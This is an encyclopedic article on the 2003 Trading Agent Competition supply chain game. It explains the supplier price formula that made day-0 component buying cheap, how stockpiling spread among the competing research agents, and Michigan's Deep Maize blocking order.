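# The Trading Agent Competition supply chain game and the rush to buy components on day 0

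## The supply chain game as first played in 2003

The Trading Agent Competition supply chain management game, or TAC SCM, is a simulated market in which six computer programs act as rival makers of personal computers. Each program, called an agent, buys components, assembles PCs and sells them over a simulated year. Twenty teams entered agents in the first tournament, in the summer of 2003. Many of them ordered most of the year's components on the first day, known as day 0, when prices were lowest and nobody yet knew how many PCs customers would want. When most agents did this, they tended to glut the market and lose money. Wellman, Estelle and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* that the field was heading for a "self destructive, mutually unprofitable equilibrium". Their own agent, Deep Maize, broke up the rush with enormous requests that tied up the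 suppliers before rivals could reach them, and average profits across the field rose. The organisers then changed the rules for 2004 and again for 2005.

### From travel agents to PC makers

The Trading Agent Competition is a research tournament that began in 2000, when Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman organised a contest at a conference in Boston. In the first game, according to the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots*, each program had to plan trips for several clients at once, buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment as prices and availability changed. Teams played versions of that game for three years. In *Trading Agents Competing*, Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003) saw apparent progress over that period, but found the absolute skill of any one agent difficult to measure.

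Agents in the travel game were assigned clients and had to serve them cheaply. Norman Sadeh of Carnegie Mellon University wanted researchers to work on supply chains, in which a firm has to find supplies, run a factory and win its customers. He conceived the new game in 2002 to encourage techniques for managing risk while trading in several markets at once, according to *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010). Much earlier work on supply chains took the view of a central planner who optimises the whole chain. Sadeh instead treated a chain as separate firms, each pursuing its own interest, so that what one firm should do depends on what the others do.

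Sadeh and Raghu Arunachalam at Carnegie Mellon designed the game with Joakim Eriksson, Niclas Finne and Sverker Janson at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, which ran it on servers in Sweden. In a 2006 article on the game, Eriksson, Finne and Janson wrote that the competition was meant to spur high-quality research into realistic trading problems. The original design goals were realism and generality, uncertainty and incomplete information, strategic interaction, and simplicity. These goals are in tension. After several years of play, Collins and his co-authors wrote that such a game must encourage strategic behaviour and be "free of unintended exploitable weaknesses". They say the first version did not meet this standard.

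### Suppliers, components and factories

A PC in the game needs a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk. There are ten component types: four processors (two brands, each in two speeds), two motherboards (each fitting only one brand of processor), two sizes of memory and two sizes of disk. Since the choice of processor determines the motherboard, there are 16 possible PC models (4 processors × 2 memory sizes × 2 disk sizes).

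Eight suppliers each make two types of component. Each brand of processor has a single supplier, while each of the remaining components has two competing suppliers. A supplier starts the game able to make 500 units a day of each of its components (its nominal capacity), after which its actual output drifts randomly from day to day. At 500 units a day each, the four processor types are enough for about 2,000 PCs a day across all six manufacturers.

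The six manufacturers have identical factories. *TacTex-03* (Pardoe and Stone, 2004), which describes a University of Texas agent, gives each factory's capacity as 2,000 production cycles a day, with each PC taking five to seven cycles. One factory can therefore make about 285 to 400 PCs a day, and all six can make about 1,700 to 2,400, which is roughly what the suppliers can support.

### One simulated day

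The game runs for 220 days, numbered 0 to 219. Each day lasts 15 seconds of real time, so a whole game takes 55 minutes. Each day, the agent has to read its messages, make all its decisions and send them to the server with no human help.

At the start of each day, the agents receive messages that include new requests for quotes (RFQs) from customers. Suppose a customer asks on day 50 for twelve PCs of a certain model by day 56. The request includes a reserve price, which is the most the customer will pay, and a penalty for each day of lateness. All six agents see the request, and each may send back a sealed bid, which its rivals cannot see. The lowest bid at or below the reserve price wins, and the winner learns of its order on day 51. If the winner delivers late, it pays the penalty for each late day. After five late days the customer cancels the order, and the agent earns nothing on it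 and owes the maximum penalty.

The same bundle holds the suppliers' answers to the agent's requests from the day before. An agent can send each supplier up to ten RFQs a day, in order of priority, each naming a component, a quantity and a delivery date. The supplier picks an agent at random, handles the next request on that agent's list, and repeats this until no requests remain. It calculates its price by a fixed formula from the capacity it still has free. If it cannot make the full quantity by the requested date, it can offer a smaller quantity on that date, the full quantity on a later date, or both. An agent that asked for 1,000 disks by day 60 might be offered 600 disks on day 60 or all 1,000 on day 64, and it can accept one of these offers or neither. Meanwhile, the supplier reserves the capacity needed for its offers, which leaves less for later requests. The agent pays when the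 parts arrive.

After checking its stock and orders, the agent sends a production schedule, which tells the factory what to build the following day, and a delivery schedule, which assigns finished PCs to customer orders. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, reduces the daily work to five decisions: what to request from suppliers, which of their offers to accept, what to build, what to ship and what to bid. These decisions depend on one another. For example, when an agent bids, it promises to deliver PCs that it may not have built yet, from components that it may not have bought.

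Agents can send requests to suppliers on day 0, but the first customer requests arrive on day 1. Day 0 is therefore the only one of the game's 220 days on which agents can request components without having seen any customer demand.

### How customer demand moves

Demand varies a great deal, both from one game to the next and within a game. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, reproduce the process from the 2003 rules. A hidden number, *Q*, sets the average number of customer requests per day. The server draws its starting value evenly from the range 80 to 320 and updates it daily:

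*Q*(tomorrow) = *τ* × *Q*(today), held between 80 and 320

The multiplier *τ* is the trend. It starts at 1, which means no change, and moves each day by a random amount between −0.01 and +0.01, within limits of 0.95 and 1/0.95 (about 1.053). The number of requests agents see is a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean *Q*, so they have to infer even today's demand level. Each request is for 1 to 20 PCs, with every quantity equally likely, so the average is 10.5. The reserve price lies anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25 times the PC's base price, which is the sum of the list prices of its components.

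Because the trend drifts slowly, demand tends to keep moving in the same direction. If *τ* reaches 1.03 and stays near it, demand grows by 3% a day and climbs from 200 requests to the ceiling of 320 in about 16 days. It then stays there until *τ* falls below 1, which takes at least four days and usually some weeks. Demand likewise stays at the floor until *τ* rises above 1.

Estelle and colleagues simulated the demand process many times and found that a game's average number of requests per day had a mean of 196 and a standard deviation of 77.4. If game averages were spread evenly from 80 to 320, their standard deviation would be only about 69, so a good share of games must average near one end of the range or the other. Low averages are more common than high ones because a given percentage change moves demand by more requests when demand is high, so the process leaves high levels faster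 than low ones.

Each request is for 10.5 PCs on average, so at the mean number of requests customers ask for about 2,060 PCs a day, close to what the suppliers and factories can produce. At the maximum they ask for 3,360, and at the minimum for 840, which is well under half of what the suppliers' nominal capacity would allow. Years far from the average are common, and a plan that suits an average year can be badly wrong for them.

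### Scoring, and four choices that mattered later

Every agent started with no stock and no money. *Toward the Development of an Intelligent Agent for the Supply Chain Management* (McMillen, 2003), an undergraduate thesis finished three months before the finals, summarises a draft of the rules. Under that draft, an agent could borrow without limit and hold any amount of stock without penalty. The server drew the yearly interest rate on loans at random between 10% and 20%. The agent with the most money at the end won the game, and tournaments ranked agents by average profit over many games.

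That draft had customers willing to pay two to three times the base price of a PC, and McMillen reasoned that an agent able to fill an order could never lose money by bidding the reserve price. Before the tournament, the range was lowered to 0.75 to 1.25 times the base price, so an agent that had paid close to list price for its parts could lose money even on a sale at the reserve price. If several overstocked agents bid against each other, prices could fall far below the reserve.

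The designers gave the game a fixed beginning and end, one of several decisions that shaped how agents played. Sadeh and his co-authors describe the game as covering the launch, steady production and phasing-out of a set of products. All agents therefore started at the same moment, when every supplier's order book was empty, and all knew which day would be the last. Components and PCs left over on that day counted for nothing. The designers intended this to punish hoarding and promote lean management. It did punish agents that bought more than they could ever use, but it didn't discourage them from buying components long before the factory needed them. Storage was free until the organisers introduced a charge in 2004, so buying early cost an agent little beyond interest.

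Profit was also the only measure of success. The game was meant to study skills such as forecasting demand and keeping production steady, but teams earned no points for these, so a team that found a cruder way to make money had every reason to use it.

The suppliers and customers are part of the server and follow fixed procedures that the organisers published in the game specification. A real supplier would presumably raise its prices or ration its output if six customers all wanted a year's stock on the same morning, but the game's suppliers kept applying their formula. Entrants could study that formula before the first match. McMillen's thesis derives an upper limit of $2.15 million on what any agent could earn in a day from the draft specification alone.

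During a game, an agent sees little of what its rivals do. A daily report gives the highest and lowest price at which each PC model sold, and under the draft rules a market summary came every 20 days. After each game, the server released a log of every action by every agent, supplier and customer. The logs were intended for research and served it well, but they also let any team look up exactly how much a successful rival had ordered, and when.

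### Strategy profiles and Nash equilibrium

Judging whether the entrants behaved sensibly requires some terms from game theory. A strategy is a complete plan of play, and a strategy profile assigns a strategy to each player. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

Suppose a market has only two PC makers, Ann and Bob, and each can either stock up on parts at the start or buy them as needed. The profits below are invented and are in millions of dollars, with Ann's listed first.

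| | Bob buys as needed | Bob stocks up |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann buys as needed** | 10, 10 | −8, 14 |
| **Ann stocks up** | 14, −8 | −5, −5 |

If both buy as needed, each makes 10. But Ann could then make 14 by stocking up, so this profile is not an equilibrium. If only Ann stocks up, Bob loses 8 and can cut the loss to 5 by stocking up too. If both stock up, neither can do better by switching alone, since going back to buying as needed would raise the loss from 5 to 8. That profile is the only equilibrium, and both firms lose money in it.

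Some profiles are also more stable than others. If both firms buy as needed, the most that either could gain by switching is 4. Game theorists call this limit an epsilon bound, and the smaller it is, the weaker the incentive to switch. They also allow mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities, for example stocking up in three games out of ten.

With six agents the table is bigger, but they all have the same factory and face the same market, so only the number using each strategy matters. Two strategies give seven profiles, from no agent stocking up to all six. The profits in each profile depend on random demand, random supplier output and the details of six complicated programs, so no one can work them out from the rules by algebra. Estelle and colleagues estimated them by playing the game repeatedly, and each game took about an hour.

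## Why the rules rewarded buying on the first day

### The price formula

Agents stocked up on day 0 because of the formula that suppliers used to set their prices. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give the price of a component for delivery *i* days ahead, which is equivalent to:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × available capacity / (500 × *i*))

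The term 500 × *i* is the supplier's nominal capacity over those *i* days, and available capacity is the part of it not yet promised to anyone. When suppliers looked ahead, they assumed that they would make exactly 500 units a day, whatever their current output. Available capacity could therefore never exceed 500 × *i*, and the formula comes to the same thing as:

price = base price × (0.5 + 0.5 × share of capacity already booked)

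A supplier's price ranged from half the base price when its order book was empty to the full base price when the book was full. On day 0 every order book was empty, so every component cost half its base price for every delivery date in the year. The price could return to that level later but never fall below it.

Suppose a part has a base price of $1,000 and an agent wants it in 30 days. The supplier's nominal capacity over that period is 15,000 units. If nothing is booked, the part costs $500. If other orders already take up 8,000 units, 7,000 remain, and the price is $1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 7,000/15,000), or about $767.

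Suppliers also planned to make each order as late as its due date allowed. If those 8,000 units are all due on day 30, they fill the last 16 days of the period and leave the first 14 free, so a request for delivery on day 14 still gets the $500 price. Pardoe and Stone saw that an agent could save money by taking delivery before it needed the parts.

Requests that arrived on day 0 didn't push up each other's prices. An agent whose request came last in the queue might wait months for its parts, but it still paid half price. In the 2003 finals, one agent bought only on day 0 and paid exactly 50% of base price on average. Kiekintveld and colleagues report that the agents that bought from day 3 onwards paid averages of 63% to 80% for those later purchases. Deep Maize blocked many of the first-day orders in those games, so later prices were probably higher in games where the orders went through.

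On day 0 no supplier was busy, so an agent could get the lowest price without forecasting its needs. This was easy to miss. In the thesis, McMillen read the formula as a reward for forecasting, since an agent that knew its needs early could order while suppliers still had room. McMillen expected that agents would seldom get the full discount because suppliers would usually be busy.

### What half price was worth

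If a PC's four parts have base prices adding up to $2,000, they cost $1,000 on day 0. Customers' maximum prices for the PC range from 0.75 to 1.25 times the base price, or $1,500 to $2,500. An agent selling at the customer's maximum would make at least $500 over the cost of parts on every PC. If it had paid full price for the parts, it would lose money on half of the requests. Rivals could bid the selling price well below the maximum, but an agent that paid $1,000 for parts could lower its price much further before losing money than one that paid $2,000.

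An agent could order parts on day 0 for delivery on day 150, lock in the half price and pay nothing until they arrived. There was no storage charge in 2003, so an agent that received parts before it needed them lost only interest. At a yearly rate of 15%, the middle of the range in the draft rules, holding a $500 part for 100 of the 220 days costs about $34. The same part might cost $200 or $300 more if the agent waited to buy it.

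Expected shortages were another reason to buy early. McMillen expected components to be the limiting factor in most games and pointed out that an agent could use a huge first-day order to corner the supply of one part. An agent that cornered all the processors could stop its rivals from building any PCs. The University of Minnesota team, which included McMillen, estimated that suppliers could support only 1,000 PCs a day. The correct figure is about 2,000, because each supplier made 500 units a day of each of its two components and the team counted only 500 units per supplier. Expecting a shortage, the team designed its agent, MinneTAC, to order heavily.

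### A lottery for delivery dates

If six agents all asked for months of production on the same day, most of them had to wait. Suppliers picked agents at random and set aside capacity for each offer as they made it, so who waited longest depended on luck.

Suppose each agent's top request to one supplier is for 8,800 units of the same component, as soon as possible. (The University of Texas agent's first request was this size.) At 500 units a day, the supplier needs 17.6 days to fill each request. The first agent picked gets its parts around day 18, the second around day 36 and the sixth around day 106, almost halfway through the game. The gaps could be even wider if the supplier picked one agent twice before picking another at all.

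An agent also needed four kinds of part, and it faced a separate draw at each supplier. Processors that arrived early were no use to an agent whose motherboards came in the second half of the year. Pardoe and Stone saw an offer to deliver 8,800 units a few days before the end of a game, when the agent could not have used them all. Estelle and colleagues expected large first-day orders to leave many agents without a key component until well into the year.

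Zhang (2005), in *Negotiation Mechanism for TAC SCM Component Market*, describes late deliveries as another source of luck. Suppliers planned on making 500 units a day and often delivered late when their output drifted below that. A manufacturer that had promised PCs to customers could do nothing about the delay.

### How much the first day decided

In *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM*, Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues (2004) tried to measure how much an agent's first-day offers determined its final profit. For each agent, they calculated the average delivery date of its components, weighted by order value. They then looked closely at one game in which customers sent about 300 requests a day, close to the maximum. Tabaluka and Eini were variants of the team's own agent, MinneTAC.

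| Agent | First-day orders, at base price ($ million) | Average delivery day | Final profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabaluka | 118.5 | 74 | 31.2 |
| RedAgent | 114.8 | 92 | 30.7 |
| arnoch | 42.2 | 92 | 23.2 |
| MinneTAC | 95.5 | 102 | 20.8 |
| team2 | 2.0 | 51 | 8.9 |
| Eini | 72.3 | 120 | 7.9 |

(The paper prints RedAgent's orders as $14.8 million, but it also lists a discount of $57.4 million, which is half of $114.8 million.)

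The most useful comparison is between MinneTAC and Eini, which used the same sales strategy and each requested $142.9 million of components on day 0. Suppliers offered MinneTAC $28.3 million of parts on the dates it wanted, and Eini $21.2 million. MinneTAC ended up with more parts, got them 17 days earlier on average and earned $12.9 million more. We can't tell from a single game how much of that gap came from the draw. The table also shows that first-day orders were not the only factor in earnings, since arnoch ordered less than half as much as MinneTAC and still earned more.

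The team then analyzed games played at a conference in Pittsburgh in October 2003, where entrants did not change their agents between games. They selected the 20 games with the most PCs ordered per agent and the 20 with the fewest. In the busy games, the correlation between an agent's first-day orders and its final profit was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agents with later deliveries also tended to earn less, although the printed coefficient appears to contain a typo.

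In the slow games both relationships reversed. The correlation between first-day orders and profit was −0.32, so agents that bought more tended to do worse. Later delivery correlated with higher profit (0.39). Ketter and colleagues suggest that agents with poor offers turned them down and so avoided being left with parts they couldn't sell at a profit.

They conclude that one could predict the winner of a busy game from the suppliers' first replies, which seems too strong. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in profit, and it reflects both luck and choice, since an agent's first-day orders depend on what it asked for and what suppliers offered. The reversal is more informative. A large first-day order was a bet on high demand, placed before any customer had appeared.

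### Why the group could lose

An agent could reduce this risk slightly because it sent its requests on day 0 but didn't have to accept the suppliers' offers until day 1, when the first customer requests had arrived. Pardoe and Stone designed their agent to ask for the most components it could need and then accept only some of the offers, depending on how many customer requests had arrived. Their simulations showed that games with few customer requests at the start tended to have fewer overall. But one day's requests were only a rough guide to a year of shifting demand, and the agent could not cancel its orders later.

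Once an agent had accepted suppliers' offers, it had to pay for the parts whether or not it sold any PCs, so their cost was sunk. This removed the usual floor under PC prices. A firm that buys parts as it needs them will stop selling when the price of a PC drops below the cost of its parts, but an agent that already has the parts has no reason to stop, because anything left at the end of the game is worth nothing. If the parts for a PC cost $1,000 and the best available price is $600, the agent loses $400 by selling and $1,000 by not selling. Pardoe and Stone's agent therefore ignored what it had paid for a part and counted only the cost of replacing it, which was zero if the agent already had enough to last the game.

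If several agents are in this position in a slow year, each has reason to undercut the others. Ketter and colleagues describe a game with about 99 customer requests a day, where customers wanted roughly half the PCs that the suppliers could support. The PC model they examined mostly sold for far less than 75% of its base price, and each of the six agents lost between $10.4 million and $39.8 million. Team2, which had ordered almost nothing on day 0 of the busy game, lost the least.

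An agent that foresaw all this might still have stocked up, because its rivals' orders made waiting more expensive. Suppose each rival that buys early books one-sixth of a supplier's capacity. Under the price formula, each of them adds one-twelfth of the base price to what a later buyer pays. If a part's base price is $1,000, an agent that waits pays $500 when no rival has bought early, $583 when one has, $750 when three have and $917 when five have. In the last case, it has to sell PCs in competition with five rivals that paid $500 for the same part.

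Waiting would have cost the six agents much less if they had all waited. Suppose that on day 50 a supplier has orders for 5,000 units, all due within the next ten days. An agent that orders the $1,000 part for delivery 50 days later finds four-fifths of the capacity free and pays $600. The penalty for waiting therefore came mostly from other agents buying early. Estelle and colleagues expected a race in which agents would request more and more on day 0, until each was requesting everything it hoped to use in the whole game.

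This argument alone doesn't prove that the group must lose on average. Early buying also saved the six agents money, which they kept unless competition forced them to lower PC prices. In a busy year they could use all the parts and keep much of the saving. In a slow year they passed the saving on to customers through low PC prices and lost more money besides. The net effect depends on how often slow years came up and how far prices fell in them, neither of which can be worked out from the formula. The Michigan team also had its own reason to dislike the rush. It had built Deep Maize to track demand and adjust its buying through the year, which gave it little advantage if agents bought most of their parts on day 0. But when the team later measured the effect in simulations without a blocking agent, each additional early buyer lowered the six agents' combined profit by about $21 million.

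## How stockpiling spread before the 2003 finals

### A forecast from Minnesota

Five weeks before the first tournament games in June 2003, McMillen finished a thesis describing how an agent could corner the supply of a part with one huge first-day order. The agent could then charge the customer's maximum price for every PC that needed the part. McMillen thought that successful agents would probably try this, and suggested detecting it by sending suppliers small requests with no intention of buying and using the replies to work out how much capacity rivals had taken.

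McMillen correctly predicted that agents would place very large orders on day 0, but the thesis treats such an order as a way for one agent to deprive the others of parts. It does not consider what would happen if all six agents stocked up simply because parts were cheap. Most of the big orders in June were for parts the agents meant to use.

### June: the first large orders

The qualifying round ran from 16 to 27 June. It was mainly a chance for teams to find bugs, and the organisers eliminated nobody. Some agents performed badly, including Pennsylvania State University's, which lost an average of $120 million a game.

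Early in the round, the Michigan team noticed an odd pattern in the bank balance of Jackaroo, from the University of Western Sydney. The balance climbed steadily, dropped sharply and then climbed again. Jackaroo was placing large orders over the first seven days for delivery at regular intervals, and its balance dropped each time it paid for a delivery.

Estelle and colleagues later found in the game logs that the University of Texas agent, TacTex, had started even sooner. In its first qualifying game, it asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component. With four types of processor, that is enough for 32,000 PCs, or about three months of production at full speed. Many other agents bought modestly on day 0 in this round, but TacTex bought more and started earlier. It won the round with an average profit of $33.7 million, more than twice that of the runner-up. Pardoe and Stone, who built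 TacTex, attributed the win partly to being among the first to order on day 0.

### July: the two seeding rounds

Each agent played 60 games in the first seeding round, from 7 to 11 July, and 66 in the second, from 14 to 18 July. The table ranks all twenty entrants by their second-round results and gives average profits in millions of dollars. The qualifying figures are weighted averages.

| Agent | Entrant | Qualifying | Seeding 1 | Seeding 2 |
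|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | University of Texas | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| RedAgent | McGill University | 15.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| Botticelli | Brown University | 13.9 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| Jackaroo | University of Western Sydney | 14.9 | 35.6 | 19.2 |
| WhiteBear | Cornell University | −3.2 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| PSUTAC | Pennsylvania State University | −120.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| HarTAC | Harvard University | 12.4 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
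| UMBCTAC | University of Maryland, Baltimore County | −13.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |
| Sirish | not listed | −109.4 | −0.2 | 8.3 |
| Deep Maize | University of Michigan | 1.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| TAC-o-matic | Uppsala University | 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| RonaX | Xonar GmbH | −0.9 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| MinneTAC | University of Minnesota | 10.9 | 6.6 | −0.3 |
| Mertacor | Aristotle University of Thessaloniki | 9.3 | −0.4 | −3.5 |
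| zepp | Politehnica Bucharest | −24.8 | −7.8 | −5.5 |
| PackaTAC | North Carolina State University | −5.1 | −25.7 | −5.7 |
| Socrates | University of Essex | −48.9 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Argos | Bogazici University | 3.7 | −4.2 | −8.4 |
| DummerAgent | not listed | −8.1 | −20.6 | out |
| DAI hard | University of Tulsa | −11.4 | −39.1 | out |

The Michigan team found that the top five agents in the first seeding round (Jackaroo, TacTex, UMBCTAC, RedAgent and Botticelli) ordered very large quantities on day 0 and very little afterwards. By the second round, most of the field was stockpiling. Estelle and colleagues found that all nine agents that finished above Deep Maize in that round had bought heavily on day 0. Deep Maize, in tenth place, was the highest-placed agent that had not.

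This doesn't prove that stockpiling put those nine agents on top, since the most capable teams were also the most likely to spot the opportunity. Stockpiling also wasn't enough by itself, as MinneTAC's designers favoured large first-day orders too and their agent finished with a small loss. But Pardoe and Stone, watching the same games, saw that agents that ordered on the first day made very high profits when demand was high and lost money when it was low, and on average did much better than agents that didn't.

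Pardoe and Stone also had reason to think that these scores overstated the benefit of first-day buying and that the results might not last. Most preliminary games included some agents that could not compete with the stockpilers, and sometimes an agent failed to turn up at all, which left more customers for the others. With six strong agents in a game, the risk of ending up with unused parts would be much greater.

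Average profits are consistent with this account. The 18 agents that played in both seeding rounds made a mean profit of $8.3 million in the first and $8.8 million in the second. Stockpiling had spread, but the field as a whole was not yet losing money, so a team deciding what to do in mid-July had good reason to stockpile too.

### How the idea travelled

Teams could discover day-0 buying by reading the game logs, and many practised against each other on public servers in the months before the tournament. Dong, Tai and colleagues (2004) say in *HarTAC* that what they learned on those servers greatly influenced the design of Harvard's agent. They call the low opening prices the "day-0 effect".

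Yet nobody raised the subject on the competition's message boards. Estelle and colleagues suggest that entrants may have kept quiet because they knew how sensitive it was. They are guessing about the other entrants, but this was true of their own team at Michigan, which had seen the opportunity in the rules before play began and did not want to encourage others to take it. Instead, the team compiled detailed records of how each rival bought parts on day 0.

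Silence about stockpiling probably helped the agents that had started early, since slower teams took longer to catch up. The entrants also never openly discussed whether they would all be better off buying less.

### How the leading agents bought parts

The leading agents differed in how much they relied on buying components on the first day, and TacTex relied on it heavily. In its developed form, it sent each supplier five requests for each component, for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units, in that order. It asked for delivery on day 1, which was impossible, so each supplier replied with the earliest date it could deliver the full amount. Pardoe and Stone halved the size each time, which let the agent accept almost any total between 8,800 and 17,050. For a target of 12,000 units, for example, it could accept the offers for 8,800, 2,200 and 550, which total 11,550.

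Before accepting, TacTex also simulated its production for the whole game to check that the parts would arrive in usable combinations. After the first few days it bought only to top up its stock, looking no more than 50 days ahead and aiming to keep at least 750 of each processor and 1,500 of every other part for most of the game.

These were large requests for one agent. If all six agents had asked a supplier for 17,050 units of a component, the supplier would have needed 205 of the game's 220 days to make the total of 102,300 at its nominal capacity. Pardoe and Stone manually set the amounts to accept. They considered having the agent learn them from past games, but doubted that data from the seeding rounds would apply to the more aggressive opponents they expected in the finals.

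Brown University's Botticelli was also among the agents that bought very little after day 0. In SIGecom Exchanges' *Editor's Note* (2004), Amy Greenwald, who worked on Botticelli, writes that both it and TacTex built models of the market and tried to find the best decisions under them. Botticelli treated bidding as a mathematical optimisation problem that allowed for random changes in the market. This sophisticated method did not address how many parts to buy before the first customer arrived.

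PackaTAC, from North Carolina State University, did the opposite. Dahlgren and Wurman (2004), in *PackaTAC*, describe a fairly simple, low-risk agent that kept little stock and never bid for more orders than it could handle. It could afford to be patient because it had ten chances to win work for any given production day, and it adjusted its profit margins to follow market prices. According to Dong and colleagues, it bought parts in small quantities as it sold PCs. It did well when demand was low but missed much of the profit in busy games because it lacked cheap stock. (Peter Wurman had helped to found the competition with Michael Wellman, so both founders' teams entered agents built to buy through the year.)

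Accounts conflict on how much McGill University's RedAgent relied on buying on day 0. The Michigan team listed it in July among the agents that bought heavily on day 0 and little later, but by the second semifinal they described it as one that kept buying through the game and did not rely too much on the first day. Dong and colleagues call it the most successful of the aggressive day-0 buyers. In the busy post-tournament game that Ketter and colleagues analysed, it ordered almost as much on day 0 as the largest buyer. The simplest explanation is that RedAgent stocked up at the start and could also buy effectively later. The McGill team may also have changed its agent between July and August.

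HarTAC's designers combined the two approaches. So many rivals placed massive first-day orders that suppliers became backlogged, and the agent usually couldn't start production until around day 60, more than a quarter of the way through the game. The designers therefore planned for 300 PCs a day over the remaining 160 days, and HarTAC ordered parts for 48,000 PCs in three batches on day 0. After that, it bought more when prices were good or stocks ran low.

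Harvard's agent, HarTAC, also used a tactic close to the one McMillen had predicted. It sent one supplier a request so large that the supplier could finish it only in the last days of the game, then refused the offer. Rivals further down the queue got very late delivery dates, while HarTAC bought the same part from the other supplier that made it. Dong and colleagues called this "sabotage", but they do not say when they added it or measure how well it worked.

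### Why Deep Maize held back

Deep Maize counted customers' requests each day and used the count to update its estimate of the hidden demand level and its trend, across 2,651 possible combinations of the two. It then projected future demand and calculated how many PCs the market should absorb and at what price. It assumed it would win one-sixth of those sales and ordered parts to match, plus a reserve of about six days' use.

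Deep Maize's plan could change considerably with demand, according to the equilibrium formula that Kiekintveld and colleagues give for these calculations. At an average demand of 196 requests a day, the six agents together should make about 1,520 PCs a day, so Deep Maize would plan to make about 250. Its share falls to 140 at the minimum of 80 requests and rises to more than 310 at the maximum of 320. An agent that can tell these cases apart and buys accordingly avoids both shortages and unsold stock.

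However, buying this way cost more than stocking up on day 0. By the same formula, one more part cost 88% of its base price at average demand, and Deep Maize would accept offers for its longer-term needs up to roughly that level. It would pay less on average, because suppliers charged less for the parts they sold first. But a rival that had stocked up on day 0 paid only 50% of the base price for every part. The rival might have the wrong number of parts, but it had paid much less for each one. And once rivals had filled the suppliers' order books, Deep Maize could not easily buy more when demand rose.

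The Deep Maize team did not want to speed up a rush on day 0, because it would waste their agent's forecasting, so in the preliminary rounds the agent treated day 0 like any other day. Estelle and colleagues admit that they never really expected other teams to miss the opportunity to stockpile. Their restraint does not seem to have slowed anyone down, and Deep Maize averaged less than $2 million in each of the first two rounds.

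### 11 August: the first semifinal

The 18 remaining agents played the first semifinal on 11 August, at an artificial intelligence conference in Acapulco, Mexico. The organisers put the top six from the second seeding round in one heat with the bottom three, and the nine in the middle in the other. Each heat had nine games, and the best six agents went through. Their average profits, in millions of dollars, were:

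| Place | Heat 1 | Profit | Heat 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PackaTAC | 18.31 | Sirish | 15.86 |
| 2 | PSUTAC | 17.81 | MinneTAC | 13.92 |
| 3 | RedAgent | 12.75 | UMBCTAC | 10.78 |
| 4 | Botticelli | 5.69 | Deep Maize | 10.51 |
| 5 | WhiteBear | 5.26 | HarTAC | 2.59 |
| 6 | TacTex | 1.85 | TAC-o-matic | −1.24 |

Orders from day-0 requests were now very large. In heat 1, the agents together ordered an average of 59,390 units of each component from each supplier this way, or 54% of what a supplier could make in the whole game at nominal capacity. In heat 2, the figure was 46,989, or 43%. Profits were well below July's level. Counting all nine agents, the average was a profit of $3.0 million in heat 1 and a loss of $3.1 million in heat 2.

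PackaTAC, sixteenth in the seeding, beat all six top seeds. Each agent played only six of its heat's nine games, and they did not all face the same demand, so this result is not strong evidence that cautious buying had begun to work better. TacTex came sixth partly because it was the only agent to play in all four low-demand games in its heat. Network trouble at the venue also hurt teams that ran their agents from Acapulco, including Jackaroo, which had won the first seeding round but was now eliminated.

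Deep Maize now bought a moderate amount of components on day 0. The Michigan team had also devised a request that would block its rivals' first-day orders, but held it back because it was fairly confident of reaching the top six without it. Rivals increased their first-day orders further, and Deep Maize came fourth, behind three agents that bought heavily on day 0. The team considered this a weak result, although the average of $10.5 million was Deep Maize's best so far and only $0.3 million below third place. Fourth place qualified it for the second semifinal the next morning, against PackaTAC, PSUTAC and RedAgent, the top three from the other heat.

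## The blocking order and the 2003 result

### A request for 170 days of parts

In the hours after the first semifinal, the Michigan team switched on the tactic it had held back. On day 0, Deep Maize would ask every supplier for 85,000 units of each component that supplier made, for delivery by day 30. At 500 units a day, 85,000 units would take 170 days, so no supplier could meet the date. The team wanted the request to fill the suppliers' order books while they answered the other agents' requests.

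If a disk supplier happens to pick Deep Maize's request first, it can deliver 14,000 disks by day 30 and the full 85,000 by day 172, allowing two days for negotiation and shipping. It offers Deep Maize a choice between the two and reserves its capacity up to day 172. If it then picks TacTex's request, which is for 8,800 disks as soon as possible, it has no free capacity before day 172 and offers delivery around day 190. A factory could build only about 10,000 PCs of all models in the 30 days left after that.

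On day 1, Deep Maize accepts the 14,000 disks and so turns down the 85,000. The supplier had held the extra capacity only until then and is now free to sell it, as Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman explain in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*. But the rivals' day-0 requests have already gone to waste.

HarTAC's "sabotage" had targeted one supplier of a part while the agent bought from the other. Deep Maize tried to block every supplier of every part at once, and it kept the early deliveries for itself. If it had come first in every queue, it would have received 14,000 units from each of the 16 pairings of supplier and component, enough half-price parts for 56,000 PCs. HarTAC's first-day orders covered 48,000. Deep Maize could therefore have become a stockpiler too, though Estelle and colleagues judged that it could use up 14,000 units of a part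 by the end of the game.

Suppliers still picked agents at random, so Deep Maize did not always come first, and a rival picked earlier kept its place. If one request for 8,800 units was ahead of Deep Maize's, the partial offer shrank to about 5,200 units and the full offer moved to about day 190. If earlier requests had taken more than 50 days of capacity, the supplier could not finish 85,000 units before the game ended, so it made no full offer and the block failed. Three requests of TacTex's size would have been enough. Each supplier also made two components, so Deep Maize had to give one of its two blocking requests second priority.

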